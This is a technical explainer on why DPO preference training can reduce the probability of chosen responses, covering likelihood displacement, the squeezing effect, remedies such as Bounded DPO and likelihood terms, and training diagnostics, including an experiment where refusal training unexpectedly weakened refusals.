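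Some decline in the chosen responses' probability is normal. If these responses are typical samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive, so any change from the reference model lowers it. *MaPPO* (2025) traces this argument to later work by Rafailov, who concluded that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. Strictly, the argument applies to fresh samples, so training on particular responses can still raise their probability. The argument matters most when the chosen response is the model's own ordinary output, as in the toxicity experiments.

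### A model with three responses

Suppose a model can write only three responses: A with probability 0.90, B with 0.09 and C with 0.01. B is the chosen response and C the rejected one. The model has a separate score, or logit, for each response, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

A unit step that only pushes C down lowers C's logit by $1-0.01=0.99$ and raises each other response's logit by that response's probability. A's logit rises by 0.90 and B's by 0.09, so the most likely response gains the most.

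| Step | A | B (chosen) | C (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Push C down | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| Push C down and B up equally | 0.784 | 0.213 | 0.003 |
| Push A down instead | 0.882 | 0.107 | 0.011 |

Pushing C down alone roughly halves the probability of B, the response the developer wants. But DPO also pushes B up with the same weight. Together, the two pushes leave A's logit unchanged, raise B's by 1 and lower C's by 1, so B's probability more than doubles. When the logits are independent and the pushes are equal, the chosen response always gains probability. In this example, B would lose probability only if the push up were less than about 44% as strong as the push down.

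Real models differ from the example in two ways. First, they compute every logit from shared parameters, so an update for one response also changes the logits of others. Second, the upward and downward pushes can be unequal, because once two responses have diverged, their tokens follow different text and the pushes act on different predictions. If the next token of the chosen response already has a probability of 0.95, its logit gets an upward push of only 0.05, while a rejected token with a probability of 0.05 gets a downward push of 0.95.

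### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability during successful training. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The paper attributes displacement to similarity between the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses.

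The simplest case has one-token responses. As in the argument about a single direction, let $e_y$ be the output embedding of token $y$. If training changes only the final activations, each token's logit moves in proportion to

$$\langle e_z,\;e_{y_w}-e_{y_l}\rangle,$$

where $z$ is any token. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding measures how negative an answer is and the second how emphatic. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (2, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the activations along (−1, −1), which changes the logits by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If "No" started at 0.85, "Never" at 0.05 and "Yes" at 0.10, they end at about 0.53, 0.004 and 0.46. The model has learned to prefer "No" to "Never" by becoming less negative. In practice, training also adjusts the embeddings, which pushes "No" up directly, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

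Razin and colleagues tested this on statements that a model had to accept or reject in one token. After SFT, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, in up to ten separate runs that each used a different prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Fall in chosen token | Opposite or doubtful answers that gained |
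|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The harmful shifts were often temporary. After five steps, "Yes" was among the biggest gainers in all eight of OLMo's stable runs, up by 0.40 on average. By step 25, different spellings of "no" had become the biggest gainers instead. In Gemma, "No" had gained 0.82 by step 5, and "yes" was among the leading gainers in only two of ten runs. Training on one pair can therefore briefly favour the opposite answer, which could matter if a developer stops early, but the test doesn't show that training usually ends this way.

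For longer responses, the researchers add up the final-layer activations at every token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums for the chosen and rejected responses, their similarity score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. An exact copy scores 0, the highest possible value when the norm of $H_l$ is no greater than that of $H_w$. But training on an exact copy would do no harm, because the gradient is zero, so the score is better for ranking pairs than for measuring damage. Longer rejected responses also tend to score higher, because they add more terms to the sum and nearly all the products between activations are positive.

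To test the score, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each group with a different score. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, didn't predict the decline. However, the two responses in most UltraFeedback pairs came from different models, so the test probably included few near-copies of the kind that planting an error produces.

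### When refusal training reduced refusals

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues tested pairs that a developer might really use. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B write two responses to each of about 435 unsafe prompts. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. They then trained the models on 85% of the prompts for one epoch. On those prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the remaining prompts.

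The models already refused most of the requests, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Training on those pairs lowered the probability of the rejected refusal and evidently weakened refusals in general. Training only on pairs in which both responses complied also reduced refusals. Both kinds of pairs had higher length-adjusted similarity scores than pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer.

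These pairs were on-policy, so sampling from the model doesn't prevent displacement. But in *More is Less*, pairs from a model's own samples gave the safest models. Those pairs matched the best of several samples with the worst, so fewer of them may have contained two equivalent refusals. The learning rate may matter too. Razin and colleagues used $5\times10^{-6}$, the highest rate that still lowered the loss and 50 times the rate in their other tests.

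### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the decline to lowering the probability of rejected responses that are already improbable. This moves probability from almost everything else to the model's most likely output, as in the second row of the three-response table. They call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the rejected response is less likely and when the model's probabilities are already concentrated on a few options. Lowering the probability of A, the most likely response in the table, instead raises the probabilities of both B and C.

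One study trained Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with up to 1.8 billion on 5,000 pairs from public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, it tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. None of these became more likely during DPO. The probability of the rejected response fell fastest, that of its paraphrases fell more slowly, and the decline was steeper after longer SFT.

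To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. SFT had raised the chosen response's log-probability only from −130 to −90. The model had become much more confident in its top predictions, which may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO. But these tokens don't form a response the model would write, and eight epochs is longer than DPO is usually run.

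*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) also reports that both responses lost probability when DPO taught models to prefer correct or efficient programs, even after SFT. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the explanation to models that process images. It attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already tell apart from the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the gradient that lowers the rejected response's probability can remain too large.

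In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo and colleagues trace squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply. To discourage steps along those directions, they slightly perturb the output layer before computing each update. They report consistent improvements over DPO on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

It would probably be a mistake to stop lowering the rejected response's probability altogether. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the DPO loss into a part that raises the chosen response's probability and a part that lowers the rejected response's. The first part did most to move models towards their final behaviour on familiar prompts. The second had no clear effect on those prompts but shaped behaviour on unfamiliar ones later in training, so it may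 help DPO generalise better than SFT. This fits the experiment with Gemma's frustrated replies, where training on calm replies alone didn't help but training on calm replies paired with frustrated ones did.

### How the risk depends on the source

Avoiding displacement requires chosen and rejected responses whose representations inside the model differ enough, while avoiding squeezing requires a rejected response that the model might write. The table applies both requirements to the four main sources of rejected responses. Its entries are predictions, because no experiment has compared all four.

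| Rejected response | Likely under the model? | Similar to the chosen one? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy with a planted fault | Yes, except perhaps at the fault | Very | Displacement where the texts diverge |
| Another sample from the same model | Yes | Often | Displacement between equivalent answers |
| A weaker model's answer | Often less so | Varies | Squeezing |
| Steered or deliberately bad text | Less so with stronger steering | Varies | Squeezing |

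When the rejected response is a near-copy of the preferred one, the first token where they differ is much like the one-token case. If a pair prefers "Mary Shelley" to "Percy Shelley" as the author of *Frankenstein*, training might raise the probability of a third name. A developer can check for this with little compute by giving the trained model the text before the name and looking at its most likely next tokens. The wrong name may also already be improbable under the model, which adds a risk of squeezing.

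The experiments with planted errors showed that near-copies can still be useful. On one test, CLAIR's lightly revised answers helped far more with APO-zero, which explicitly raises the chosen response's probability, than with DPO. Displacement could explain that difference, though the two losses did almost equally well on a second set of questions.

A small model's short, simple answer may be quite likely under a larger model, while a long, confused answer is not. Pairing answers from two strong models can also harm the student. In one case, training a student to prefer a 72B model's answers over a 32B model's lowered the probability of both and made the student worse. Either account could explain this result.

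For steered text, the risk of squeezing grows with steering strength. Squeezing may also have contributed to the large rise in perplexity when other models trained on GPT-2's steered pairs.

### Filtering pairs and changing what the model finds likely

In the refusal experiment, when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. But 5% is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32, so the filtered run apparently also had far fewer updates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, and keeping more brought the harm back. For safety data, a simpler rule would be to keep only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. The researchers didn't test that rule on its own, but it would remove the two kinds of pairs they showed to be harmful.

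Even an on-policy rejected response becomes unlikely as training pushes it down, so drawing fresh samples between rounds, as SPIN does, addresses squeezing. The developer must still check that the new responses differ, as the refusal experiment shows. Ren and Sutherland also warn that repeatedly training a model on its own output could amplify its existing biases.

One counterintuitive remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected response more likely, so pushing it down causes less squeezing. In tests, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against one fine-tuned only on chosen responses before DPO. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The method suits pairs in which both responses are reasonable. If the rejected responses are deliberately false or abusive, it would first teach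 the model the fault that DPO is supposed to remove.

### Adding a likelihood term

Another remedy is to add a likelihood term to the loss, like the $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ in Maiya and colleagues' persona training. In the refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop in refusals but improved them less than filtering did.

The difficulty is choosing $\alpha$. The total upward push on the chosen response has strength

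$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\alpha,$$

where $m$ is the margin. At the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, DPO contributes only 0.05. Setting $\alpha=1$ adds 20 times as much, and the added part stays constant while DPO's part shrinks. This assumes that both terms add up log-probabilities over all tokens. A library that averages the likelihood term over tokens makes it much weaker for the same $\alpha$.

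In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with $\alpha=1$ for 100 epochs on a small dataset drifted almost as far from the reference model as one trained with plain DPO. The term also makes training more like SFT, and Geng and colleagues' first test showed that SFT is a poor choice when a weak model wrote the chosen responses.

### Bounded DPO

Cho and colleagues limit how much the loss can fall through the rejected response alone. Their method, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability under the policy with a mixture of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. With $\rho_\theta$ again the factor by which training has changed a response's probability, the margin becomes

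$$m=\beta\Big[\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\log\big(\lambda\,\rho_\theta(y_l)+1-\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. They recommend $\lambda=0.5$. However improbable the rejected response becomes, the second logarithm can't fall below $\log 0.5$, so pushing it down adds at most $0.69\beta$ to the margin. Any further gain has to come from the chosen response.

Under the new loss, the row in this section's first table where both responses become less likely would have a loss of 1.26, higher than at the start. The row where the chosen response becomes more likely would have a loss of 0.45. The new loss is therefore lower for the outcome a developer would prefer.

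The method also guarantees a minimum for the chosen response. The margin starts at 0, so if training never raises the loss on a pair, $m$ stays at or above 0 and

$$\rho_\theta(y_w)\ \ge\ \lambda\,\rho_\theta(y_l)+1-\lambda\ \ge\ 1-\lambda.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability. This guarantee is for a single pair, because in a real dataset the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

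The table compares Bounded DPO with the alternatives on Qwen2.5 models. DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response's probability falls below its original value.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

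Bounded DPO came first each time and took no longer to train than DPO. However, its lead over DPO on IFEval is only 1.6 to 1.9 points, and with 541 test prompts the standard error of a single score is nearly 2 points. Each score also comes from a single run, with the learning rate and number of epochs chosen separately for each method. The case for Bounded DPO so far rests more on its guarantee than on these benchmarks. Cho and colleagues also have not tested it on steered or deliberately damaged responses, where limiting the push to lower their probability might help most.

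### What to log during training

The developer should plot the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately on training pairs and held-out pairs. Dividing the average implicit rewards in the training log by $\beta$ gives the average changes in log-probability. For example, an average chosen reward of −1.0 with $\beta=0.1$ means that the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 10 on average. Dividing each response's change by its number of tokens makes long and short responses comparable. The share of chosen responses that have become less likely shows whether a few pairs cause the decline.

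Ren and Sutherland's tracked responses suggest also measuring the log-probability of paraphrases of the chosen responses and the probability of the model's top token at each position. If the model is only changing its wording, the log-probability of the paraphrases should not fall much. If the top token's probability rises quickly while the probabilities of the chosen responses and their paraphrases fall, squeezing is a likely cause. *Dynamics Aware Preference Optimization for Vision Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses changes in log-probability on held-out examples to decide when to stop training.

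Distance from the reference model is also worth recording. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy on the training pairs rose together with win rate while a model stayed close to its reference model. Once the model had moved far away, the two moved in opposite directions.

A developer can't tell from log-probabilities whether the responses that became more likely are good ones. To find out, the developer has to compare the old and new models' answers at several points during training, not only at the end. In the refusal experiment, the DPO loss fell as expected while the models became less safe. Running a few dozen unsafe prompts through each checkpoint would have revealed this.
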